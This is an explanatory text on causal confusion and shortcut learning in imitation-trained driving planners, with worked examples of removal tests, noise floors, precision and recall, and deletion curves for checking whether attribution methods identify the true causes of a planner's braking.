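De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate how a model can learn the wrong cue with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. One model learns from the whole image and another from the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded driving well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the indicator is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

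A made-up example shows why training doesn't correct this. Suppose 1,000 frames contain ten stops, each with 30 frames of braking, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails in the first frame of each stop and again just after the driver releases the brake. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate without using any information about the road. But once the model is driving, the light is off when a pedestrian steps out, so the model doesn't brake and the light stays off.

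Seeing the dashboard gives the model more information but makes it drive worse. Testing on recordings it hasn't seen won't reveal the problem, because a human was driving in those too, and the light predicts the driver's actions just as well. The correlation breaks only when the model's own actions determine what it sees next.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two models of the same design, only one of which received the car's past path. The model with the past path predicted the recorded driving better (perplexity of 0.834 versus 0.989, where lower is better), but it averaged more collisions when driving (6.49 versus 3.38). This result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't prove it, because the collision counts varied a lot and nobody changed the past path to check whether the model was copying it.

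*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this copycat problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran into causal confusion. In early experiments, giving PlanT 2.0 its current speed did more harm than good, so they left it out, and the planner can't determine whether it is already stationary.

### Finding the right cues by trying them out

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which parts of the input the model should use:

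1. Split the input into separate factors, such as the pedestrian and the dashboard light.
2. Train one network to act on any subset of the factors, by hiding some at random and telling the network which ones are hidden.
3. Let the network act with different subsets and record its total reward, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.
4. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each factor helps, and keep the useful ones.

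The regression makes the search manageable. Thirty factors have more than a billion subsets, but the regression needs only one weight per factor.

The experiments used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with the previous action added to the input as a misleading cue. In the games, this action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. On the control tasks, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. In two of the games, the method did as well as a network that had never seen the number. Asking an expert worked on the control tasks but not in the games.

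They never tried the remedy on driving, where it would be harder to apply. It requires factors that are already separate, and a camera image isn't divided into "pedestrian" and "dashboard light". Testing bad subsets of the factors also means letting the car drive badly, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### Telling a wrong model from a wrong score

Suppose an attention map highlights the dashboard light while the vehicle is braking for a pedestrian. Either the model really is using the light, or the model is sound and the map is misleading. The engineer can find out by changing the light and the pedestrian separately. With invented figures, the planned braking might be:

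| Scene | Model that uses the light | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out, light on | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Pedestrian steps out, light off | 0 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| No pedestrian, light on | 4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

If switching off the light stops the braking, the map correctly showed that the model relies on the light. If the model's plan stays the same with the light on or off, the map was wrong. To judge the model, the engineer also has to ask whether a good driver would act differently with the light off. De Haan and colleagues note that switching the light on or off would not affect an expert's braking, so a model that responds to it has learned the wrong cue.

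A model that relies on the light needs different inputs or training data, whereas a misleading map requires a better attribution method. Retraining a sound model because of a misleading map would waste time and might introduce new faults.

The row without a pedestrian guards against overdetermination, since a model might brake for either the pedestrian or the light.

### Deleting road users that should not matter

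Deciding what should matter on a real road takes human judgement. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to label the road users in Waymo's recordings that would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each 20-second scene, and a road user counted as causal if at least one of them chose it. Even under this generous rule, only 13% of road users in an average scene were causal.

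They then deleted road users from the input of three kinds of forecasting model, which predicted the future path of Waymo's own vehicle. Each model made six forecasts, and the error was the ADE between the recorded path and the closest forecast. If a road user really had no influence, deleting it should leave the forecast unchanged. The table shows how much the error changed in either direction, averaged over six trained models:

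| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| Non-causal, but only as many as there were causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |

Deleting all the non-causal road users changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the model. This effect was almost as large as that of deleting the causal ones, but it involved deleting far more road users. When equal numbers of each were deleted, the effect of deleting non-causal road users was about a third as large, so the models did respond more to the causal ones.

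In one model, MultiPath++, deleting the non-causal road users made the forecast more accurate in 43% of scenes. These improvements partly cancelled the losses in other scenes, so the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, much less than the typical change of 0.141 metres in a single scene.

Learned shortcuts are one possible explanation, since Roelofs and colleagues found that a model became more sensitive to these deletions as it overfitted its training data. The models may also have been unfamiliar with nearly empty streets, or they may have used parked cars to work out where the road was. More training data reduced the relative change from 37% with a tenth of the data to 25% with all of it. Randomly removing stationary road users during training also helped, which fits several of these explanations.

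Some of the sensitivity may not be a fault. In a queue of five cars, the labellers were told to mark only the car directly ahead, even though braking by the first car could eventually affect all the others. A model that anticipated this would be responding to a real cause, but the benchmark would count its response as an error.

These are 2022 forecasting models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current planners. The approach is still in use, though. *Beyond the Leaderboard* applies it to six driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, and uses a detector to verify that each pedestrian was removed.

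### The shortcuts in PlanT 2.0

PlanT 2.0 drives well by the usual measures. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, it had a driving score of 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the rule-based expert it imitated. Gerstenecker and colleagues nevertheless found a series of shortcuts by changing its input:

| Change or situation | What the planner did | Likely origin in the training data |
|---|---|---|
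| Construction site moved to the opposite lane | Swerved as if it were in its own lane | Construction sites always had much the same layout |
| Ego vehicle moved closer to an obstacle | Planned its usual lane change and hit the obstacle | The expert always changed lanes in the same way |
| Ego vehicle turned 10 to 15 degrees, with oncoming traffic | Planned to drive on at normal speed | The expert turned out only when the road was clear |
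| Collision has just happened | Tried to keep driving | The data contained only successful drives |

The construction site shows that a removal test can identify the right object without showing which property of it the planner used. When the cones are in the vehicle's lane, removing them stops the swerve, so "it swerved because of the cones" seems sensible. But the vehicle still swerves when the cones are moved to the other lane, which shows that the planner responds to the presence of cones but not to where they are.

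Another shortcut explains why PlanT 2.0 sped up when it got very close to a parked car that was pulling out. In CARLA, the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, so the planner can recognise the scenario and brake before the car moves. But the timing of the pull-out depends on the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays it. The ego vehicle then gets closer to the parked car than it ever did in training, and accelerates. Removing the parked car might show that it caused the early braking, but not that the planner was recognising a familiar scenario.

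Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend training data with more varied obstacles and less predictable expert driving. They didn't retrain the planner on such data, so the origins in the table are plausible but mostly untested. They report that training with slightly shifted and rotated starting positions weakened the rotation shortcut but didn't remove it. They warn that some faults may be specific to CARLA.

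Good driving scores can hide other faults too. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving policies that did well in simulation but, in near-collisions, often failed to predict in time how nearby vehicles would move. Correcting those predictions inside the model led to safer plans, which is good evidence that the plans depended on the predictions.

### Checking a planner against physics

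Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, try to find shortcuts without human labels or retraining. Their audit removes each detected object from the planner's internal list and measures how far the plan moves. It then uses the object's position, speed and type to estimate whether it could physically affect the vehicle. Leaving out an extra term for differences between driving conditions, the score is

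$$\mathrm{PCR}_i = \tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i),$$

where $\tilde I_i$ is the object's influence divided by the largest influence in the scene, and $\rho_i$ is its physical relevance, from 0 to 1. The audit flags objects with a score above 0.5, but never those with a relevance of 0.6 or more. A roadside mailbox with an influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06 scores 0.79, so the audit flags it. It would not flag a car ahead with the same influence and a relevance of 0.78.

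Guo and colleagues also test the planner with three kinds of edit:

- **Spurious:** they add or delete an irrelevant object, and the plan should stay the same.
- **Causal-link:** they change a relevant object, for example by making the car ahead brake, and the plan should respond in the right direction.
- **Distribution-shift:** they change the conditions, for example from day to night, and the plan should stay about the same.

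The first test of the audit used 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner designed to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. Of the objects the audit flagged, 95% were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of all the shortcuts. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92%, but only 34% of the flagged objects were shortcuts. The influence scores correctly included the cars and pedestrians that the planner was braking for, but they couldn't show which reasons for braking were bad.

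When an irrelevant object was added, the planner's stability score was 0.82, where 1 means no change in the plan. Hiding the flagged objects from the planner raised that score to 0.97. The planner responded correctly to causal-link edits in 69% of cases both before and after the objects were hidden, and it remained stable under changed conditions.

Such scores can mislead. Guo and colleagues also tried hiding every object with a physical relevance below 0.2, then measured stability by deleting every object below the same cut-off. Nothing was left to delete, so the planner would have scored a perfect 1.00 even if the relevance estimates had been useless. The method also hid 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

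Guo and colleagues therefore defined irrelevant objects separately from their relevance score, as stationary objects well clear of the vehicle's path. They say the definition and the score share no factor, but both depend on whether an object is in the vehicle's path. This overlap probably makes the audit look better than it would on other kinds of shortcuts.

The pedestrian in the running scene shows another weakness. The formula gives them a relevance of zero because they are standing still at the kerb, outside the vehicle's path. If the planner slowed down as a precaution, the audit could flag this as a shortcut and hide the pedestrian, even though a careful driver would also slow down because the pedestrian might step out.

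The audit of SparseDrive, a real planner, covered 81 nuScenes frames. Physically relevant objects had about 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones. However, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan about as much as an average relevant object. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares the largest of dozens of values with an average.

Hiding the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's stability only from 0.887 to 0.896, on a test that used the same definition of relevance as the audit. The plan's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that this distance can't detect a change in what the planner relies on. The flagged objects may also have had little effect.

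Other evidence also suggests that such measures can miss shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can achieve competitive driving performance using only the vehicle's own status and navigation instructions.

### Training a planner on causal effects

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a model from learning shortcuts during training. Their example is a planner that learns to slow down at intersections because other vehicles often brake there. It might then slow down at an empty intersection or react too late to a braking car elsewhere.

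In principle, matching could remove the influence of the setting, but a planner's internal features don't come with labels for every relevant setting. Tang and colleagues therefore run an existing planner, VAD, on the training data and group its internal features into 19 typical patterns. They then train a new version with added modules that estimate how much of each feature is predictable from these patterns and subtract some of it:

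$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - G\odot C.$$

Here $S$ is the original feature, $C$ is the part predicted from the patterns, and $G$ controls how much to subtract. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates the causal calculation and doesn't prove that the planner has learned the right causes. The subtraction assumes that the useful and misleading parts of a feature add together. If cars brake more often at intersections for good reasons, it could also remove useful information.

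The driving scores improved. On nuScenes, the average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.74 metres for VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD, to 0.54 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. On Bench2Drive, where the planner controls the vehicle, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%.

To test for shortcuts, Tang and colleagues gave both planners false information about the vehicle's speed:

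| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny, error | CausalVAD, error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m (9.4 times as large) | 4.80 m (8.9 times) |
| Half | 3.80 m (5.1 times) | 2.84 m (5.3 times) |
| One and a half times | 4.08 m (5.5 times) | 3.26 m (6.0 times) |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m (24.7 times) | 6.01 m (11.1 times) |

CausalVAD's errors were smaller throughout, but relative to its normal error, it was clearly more robust only when the false speed was 100 m/s (360 km/h). Some dependence on speed is also correct, because a vehicle needs to know its speed to plan a stop. Tang and colleagues describe VAD-tiny as having no inputs for the vehicle's own status, so it is unclear how the false speeds reached it.

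Adding noise to the planners' internal map features gave stronger evidence. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres, while CausalVAD's rose only from 0.54 to 0.86 metres. So CausalVAD depends less on exact map features, but a planner that wrongly ignored the map would also pass this test.

Tang and colleagues also show a scene in which another vehicle cuts in. VAD-tiny's attention was mostly on the ego vehicle's past path, while CausalVAD's was on the vehicle cutting in, and CausalVAD slowed down safely. This is encouraging, but it is only one scene, and the only evidence of why the planners acted as they did is their attention weights.

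CausalVAD gets better driving scores than VAD-tiny and is less sensitive to some kinds of noise, but this evidence doesn't show that it brakes for better reasons. Based on Tang and colleagues' example, one could test this more directly by running both planners at intersections with the other vehicles removed, and then on an ordinary stretch of road where a car ahead brakes. If the training worked as intended, CausalVAD should slow down less than VAD-tiny at the empty intersections and respond at least as strongly to the braking car.

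## Measuring whether an attribution is right

Suppose an attribution method names the red light and the slow car as the reasons for the braking in the running scene. To check this, an engineer needs a reference, meaning a separate answer to compare it with. Agreement with a reference proves different things depending on where the reference comes from:

| Reference | What agreement shows | What can go wrong |
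|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The method picks objects that people consider important | The model may have used other objects |
| Effect of an intervention | The method picks objects whose removal changes the plan | Another object can hide a cause, or the edit itself can change the plan |
| Scene with a planted cause | The method finds the object that someone put there as a reason to brake | The model may have braked for something else |
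| Planner with known rules | The method finds the object that the rules used | The method may work less well on a learned model |

The objects that people label as relevant can differ from those that cause the model's action, even when both are identified correctly. At the T-junction that Lusvarghi and colleagues studied, a car that had stopped to yield did not affect Autoware's plan, although annotators had labelled a similar car as relevant. If human labels were the reference, a method that correctly gave this car a score of zero would appear to have missed an important object.

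An intervention is usually the best reference for checking the attribution of a particular plan, because it tests the model that made the plan. A planner with known rules is more useful for testing the attribution method itself. Renz and colleagues report that the rule-based driver that PlanT imitates identifies a single vehicle as its reason for braking. An engineer could run a removal test on that driver and check whether the test finds the same vehicle.

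Attention and gradient methods need a neural network, so they can't be tested on hand-written rules. An engineer could instead train a network on recordings in which the driver brakes only for mailboxes. Before using the network as a reference, the engineer should move the mailboxes around to confirm that it learned to brake for them and not for something that usually appears near them.

### What people count as a cause

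Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied what people mention when they explain driving. They showed 54 people short overhead animations of traffic, seven of the 14 scenarios each, and asked them to explain what a blue car did. Another 382 people rated 986 of the explanations for quality and for how much each one mentioned the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws.

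Explanations that mentioned any of these tended to get higher ratings, but mentioning goals was the best predictor of both perceived quality and trust. Telling the writers that the blue car was self-driving made no clear difference. Most explanations (73%) combined at least two types of reason. For example, one mentioned both seeing a crossing and stopping to let pedestrians cross.

A removal test can check only some of the reasons given for a car's action. Gyevnar and colleagues contrast two statements about a car that stops for pedestrians. A removal test can check the first, that the car would not have stopped if the pedestrians had not been crossing. The second is that the car would have hit them if it had not stopped. This gives the purpose of stopping, but it changes the car's action and leaves the pedestrians in place, so even if it is true, it doesn't show that the model responded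 to them.

Some causes are not road users. In one scenario, a building hides a pedestrian crossing, and the blue car slows down until it has a clear view. In another, it slows down for a sharp bend. A benchmark that labels only road users would have no correct answer for the bend.

The quality ratings don't measure accuracy either. The participants explained behaviour they could see, not the workings of a driving model. They also gave slightly lower ratings to explanations written when people were asked what changes would make the car act differently. A removal result takes the same form. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the explanations people prefer help them predict what the vehicle will do.

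### Scoring a scene with eight objects

Suppose the running scene contains eight objects, and only the red light and the slow car affect the plan. The small changes for the other objects are noise. All the figures are invented:

| Object | Change in plan when removed (ADE, m) | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| Slow car | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Cyclist | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Oncoming car | 0.09 | 0.14 |
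| Parked van | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Road sign | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Litter bin | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0.22 |

If the method flags every object with a score above 0.12, it flags the red light, the pedestrian and the oncoming car. Only one of these three is a true cause, so precision is 1/3. The method found one of the two true causes, so recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac13+\tfrac12} = 0.4.$$

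Moving the threshold changes the result, although the scores stay the same:

| Flag scores above | Objects flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 8 | 25% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold can only add objects, so recall never falls. Precision can rise or fall, and adding the slow car to the list changes it here. An engineer should therefore choose the threshold on one set of scenes and report precision and recall at that threshold on another.

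Rank agreement avoids the threshold by comparing the whole order of the objects. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between object $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of objects. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings average 0. In this scene, the squared differences add up to 48, so $\rho$ is 0.43. The pedestrian accounts for 36 of the 48, because it ranks second by score and last by removal.

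But the order of the six irrelevant objects is noise. If another run put the pedestrian third by removal, followed by the oncoming car, the cyclist and the rest in the same order as before, $\rho$ would rise to 0.93, even though the same objects would matter and the method's scores would be unchanged. Giving all six the same rank in the reference keeps the correlation at 0.55 whatever order the noise puts them in.

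### Finding the noise floor

To decide which effects are real, the engineer needs to know how much the plan varies when nothing relevant has changed. The procedure is:

1. Run the model twice on the unchanged scene, varying only the random seed or the order of the inputs.
2. Measure the distance between the two plans with the same formula as in the removal test.
3. Repeat this several hundred times across many scenes.
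4. Sort the distances and take a high percentile, such as the 99th.
5. Count a removal as having an effect only if it changes the plan by more than that.

With 500 pairs of runs, the 99th percentile is roughly the fifth-largest distance. If that distance is 0.2 metres, the red light and the slow car count as causes in the scene above, but the cyclist doesn't. With only 100 pairs, the percentile would be unreliable because it would depend on the one or two largest distances.

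If the floor is set at the 99th percentile, about one in a hundred irrelevant objects will still exceed it by chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false cause is about 8% with eight irrelevant objects and 18% with twenty. A study with 3,062 removals, like that of Panda and colleagues, would produce about 31 false effects even if none of the objects mattered. Repeating the test with new seeds for every object that exceeds the floor would eliminate most of these false effects.

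The reruns must match the removal test in other ways too. If each plan in the removal test averages six sampled trajectories, each plan in the noise test should too. If the removal test uses the same random numbers with and without the object, rerunning the unchanged scene with those numbers gives a distance of zero, so the noise estimate has to come from harmless edits, such as inpainting an empty patch of road. Camera images need these control edits in any case, because rerunning an unedited image doesn't measure how the model reacts to inpainting.

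Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the same two noise floors, one for speed and one for the path, in all their scenes. This is simple, but a planner's output probably varies more at a junction, where the planner may be close to switching between stopping and driving on, than on an empty road. The same floor may be too low for the junction and too high for the empty road, so measuring it separately for each type of scene would be better.

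The choice of floor also affects the accuracy figures. If the floor were 0.5 metres instead of 0.2, the slow car would no longer count as a true cause. The method that flagged the red light, the pedestrian and the oncoming car would then have a recall of 100% instead of 50%, even though it flagged the same things.

### Labelled risks in RiskBench

In *RiskBench*, Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a large set of simulated scenes with planted risks. They wrote scripts for situations such as a car turning left across the ego vehicle's path. Two people acted out each script in the CARLA simulator, one driving the ego vehicle and the other controlling the road user that posed the risk. The researchers then replayed the recordings with different weather and lighting, and added traffic that would not interact with the ego vehicle. The 6,916 scenarios also include collisions, obstacles such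 as construction zones, and drives without any risk.

They tested ten methods for identifying the risk. These are some of the results:

| Method | Precision, interactive scenes | Recall, interactive scenes | False alarms in scenes without a risk | F1, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything within 5 m | 38.7% | 10.7% | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| Flag everything within 10 m | 43.6% | 69.1% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
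| RRL, trained on the labelled risks | 49.4% | 15.4% | 5.1% | 48.6% |
| Highest attention weight | 36.4% | 16.3% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| Removal method of Li and colleagues | 48.7% | 29.2% | 4.7% | 33.4% |

Flagging everything within 10 metres gave the highest F1 score, although this rule uses no information about what the ego vehicle's driver or planner responded to. A method for explaining a driving model should at least beat this rule. Removal did about twice as well as attention, but the two systems may differ in more than how they choose the object.

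The results also varied from frame to frame. Kung and colleagues checked how often a method identified the risk correctly throughout the last second before the critical moment. The removal method did so in 6.9% of cases and the attention method in 4.2%. QCNet, which predicts the paths of other road users and checks for overlaps with the ego vehicle's path, did so in 50.2%. An attribution based on one frame may therefore change a moment later.

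*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, criticises RiskBench for labelling only the planned risk in each scene. A method that correctly flags another hazard therefore loses precision. The labels are also based on the scenario's script, so they don't show what the model under test responded to. A driving model might slow down for one of the added cars even though their paths never cross, and an attribution that correctly identified that car would count as wrong.

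Kung and colleagues also tested whether the flagged objects are enough for safe driving. They hid every other object from a planner and measured how close the ego vehicle came to the true risk:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{flagged}}|}{D_{\text{full}}}.$$

$D_{\text{full}}$ is the smallest distance to the risk when the planner receives the whole scene, and $D_{\text{flagged}}$ is the smallest distance when it receives only the flagged objects. A low influenced ratio (IR) means that hiding the other objects made little difference to that distance. But the ratio doesn't show whether the distance shrank or grew. If $D_{\text{full}}$ is 4 metres, the ratio is 0.75 whether $D_{\text{flagged}}$ is 1 metre or 7 metres.

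When the planner received only the scripted risk, it crashed in 0.4% of interactive scenes and 5.3% of scenes with obstacles. When it received randomly chosen objects, the rates were 7.7% and 48.1%. The obstacle scenes are therefore a much harder test, since random choices avoided a crash in most interactive scenes. DSA, a method that learned to anticipate collisions, had a recall of 19.7% in interactive scenes, but the planner crashed in only 0.8% of them when it used DSA's choices. The planner can evidently avoid crashes even when the method misses the risk in most frames.

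### PlanT's one-object test

Renz and colleagues used a similar test for the original PlanT, but with only one vehicle visible at a time:

1. Run PlanT without carrying out its plan, and find the vehicle with the highest total attention weight.
2. Hide all other vehicles from the rule-based driver.
3. Let the rule-based driver control the car, and compare its driving score with its usual score.

The rule-based driver's relative score was 96.8% when it was shown the vehicles chosen by PlanT's attention and 29.1% when it was shown only the nearest vehicle. PlanT's attention weights therefore contain a lot of information about which vehicle the driver needs to avoid.

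However, the test doesn't show what affected PlanT's plan, because it never compares the plan with and without the chosen vehicle. A method that copied the rule-based driver's procedure for finding the vehicle it should brake for would score about 100% for any planner, without using any information about that planner. Conversely, if a planner braked for mailboxes, a correct attribution would name a mailbox, but it would score poorly because the rule-based driver would crash into the traffic it could not see.

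A high score is still useful evidence about PlanT, since PlanT learned from this driver and drives about as well. PlanT probably uses the vehicles that its attention weights pick out so reliably. But a vehicle can get a high weight without affecting the plan.

Renz and colleagues also tested PlanCNN, a planner that takes a drawing of the scene as input. They ranked the objects in the scene by removing each one in turn and measuring how much PlanCNN's plan changed, which gave a relative score of 82.8%. The attention and removal rankings come from different planners, so this result doesn't show that attention is more accurate. Removal may have correctly identified the vehicles that affected PlanCNN, even when they were not the ones the rule-based driver needed. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to PlanT and check them against PlanT's own plans.

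### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests the whole ranking of objects on the model itself. As in Yang and colleagues' masking test, the engineer removes the highest-scoring objects first and plots the model's output after each step. A smaller area under the curve indicates a better ranking. An insertion curve starts with an empty scene and adds the objects in the same order. A larger area is better in this case, because the original output should return quickly.

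With the braking figures from the earlier masking example (4 m/s² with the red light and the slow car, 3.2 with only the light, 2 with only the car and 0 with neither), the eight-object scene gives these curves:

| Order | Braking as objects disappear (m/s²) | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method's scores | 4, 2, 2, 2, 0, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Red light, slow car, then the rest | 4, 2, 0, then 0 | 0.125 | 0.91 |

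An area of 1 would mean full braking throughout. The method ranks the pedestrian and the oncoming car above the slow car. This ordering doubles the deletion area but barely changes the insertion area. The red light alone produces most of the braking, so any ranking that puts it first will score well on insertion.

Deletion curves have an advantage over single removals when either of two crossing cars is enough to stop the vehicle. If both cars are at the top of the ranking, the curve stays flat after the first removal and drops after the second, so the ranking gets credit for both. A reference based on single removals would count both cars as irrelevant.

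With camera images, however, the plan may change after 20 masks because the image no longer looks like a street. The engineer should compare the curve with the average curve for random orders, which shows how much the plan changes just because more of the image is missing. The comparison is still imperfect if the method tends to choose larger regions than the random orders do.

### Tests that repeat the method

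A test is circular if it evaluates a method with the same operation the method uses. Suppose an engineer scores objects by removing them one at a time and recording the changes, then checks the scores against a reference made the same way. Apart from noise, the scores will match the reference perfectly, even for the two crossing cars that both wrongly get a score of zero.

Partial circularity is harder to notice. Yang and colleagues' deletion test uses much the same masks as their search. If the model reacts to the fill rather than to what it covers, the search will tend to pick patches where the fill causes the most disruption, and those patches will then score well on the test. In Guo and colleagues' audit, a perfect stability score would have been guaranteed if the same relevance cut-off had been used to hide and delete objects. Lusvarghi and colleagues' relevance model has a small error,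 which shows that it predicts their ADE scores well. It doesn't show that adding one car to an empty road is the right way to define relevance.

To avoid this, the test should change the scene differently from the attribution method. An engineer could check a map made with grey masks by inpainting the highlighted objects, or by deleting them in a simulator. If the map still predicts which objects change the plan, the result probably doesn't depend on the grey masks.

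### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map, which scores each part of an image by its apparent importance, can also look convincing without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that describes the trained network should change.

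When researchers randomised layers of a network, ordinary gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The map's rank correlation with the original fell almost to zero if they kept the plus and minus signs, but stayed high if they ignored them.

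The outline remains because this method multiplies gradients by the picture's pixel values, so the picture is still visible even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. A map like this could outline the cars and lane markings in a street scene regardless of what the driving model had learned.

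Attention totals could fail in a similar way. A bus tends to get a higher total than a pedestrian because it covers more image patches, and it would even in a network with random weights that spread its attention evenly. If the trained network ranked the objects the same way, their sizes alone could explain the ranking, so it wouldn't be evidence of what the network had learned.

Adebayo and colleagues' other test randomises the training data. They shuffled the labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. For a driving model, one could pair each training scene with the driver's action from another scene. Retraining a large model this way would take a lot of compute, but it would be practical for one as small as KE:SAI's.

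*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to networks that locate objects. Passing them is only a minimum requirement. A program that used the network's weights as the seed for a random picture would pass, because its picture would change whenever the weights did. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed the test with fully random weights, so the test couldn't show which was most accurate.

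### A protocol for testing one action

The following steps combine these checks for a single action, such as the braking in the running scene:

1. State the question. "Which objects lowered the planned speed one second ahead?" is specific enough to determine what to measure. List the other inputs that could be causes too, such as the speed limit and the vehicle's recent motion.
2. Fix the intervention before looking at any results. Decide whether to remove an object or change its behaviour, what will fill the gap, and whether other road users can react.
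3. Measure the noise with reruns of the unchanged scene. If the test edits images, include control edits of about the same size as the objects.
4. Test joint removals. Eight objects take eight single removals and 28 pairs. Remove all eight together as well, because a large change that no single object or pair can explain suggests that a larger group is responsible.
5. Repeat the whole test with several seeds, and report how often each object exceeds the noise floor. The rankings for Alpamayo 1 changed so much between runs that a single run would not have been enough.
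6. Check the procedure on planted causes, using a planner whose reasons for braking are known. Include a scene with two causes that are each sufficient and a scene with no cause at all. Keep the same intervention and threshold, and report the precision and recall alongside the attribution.
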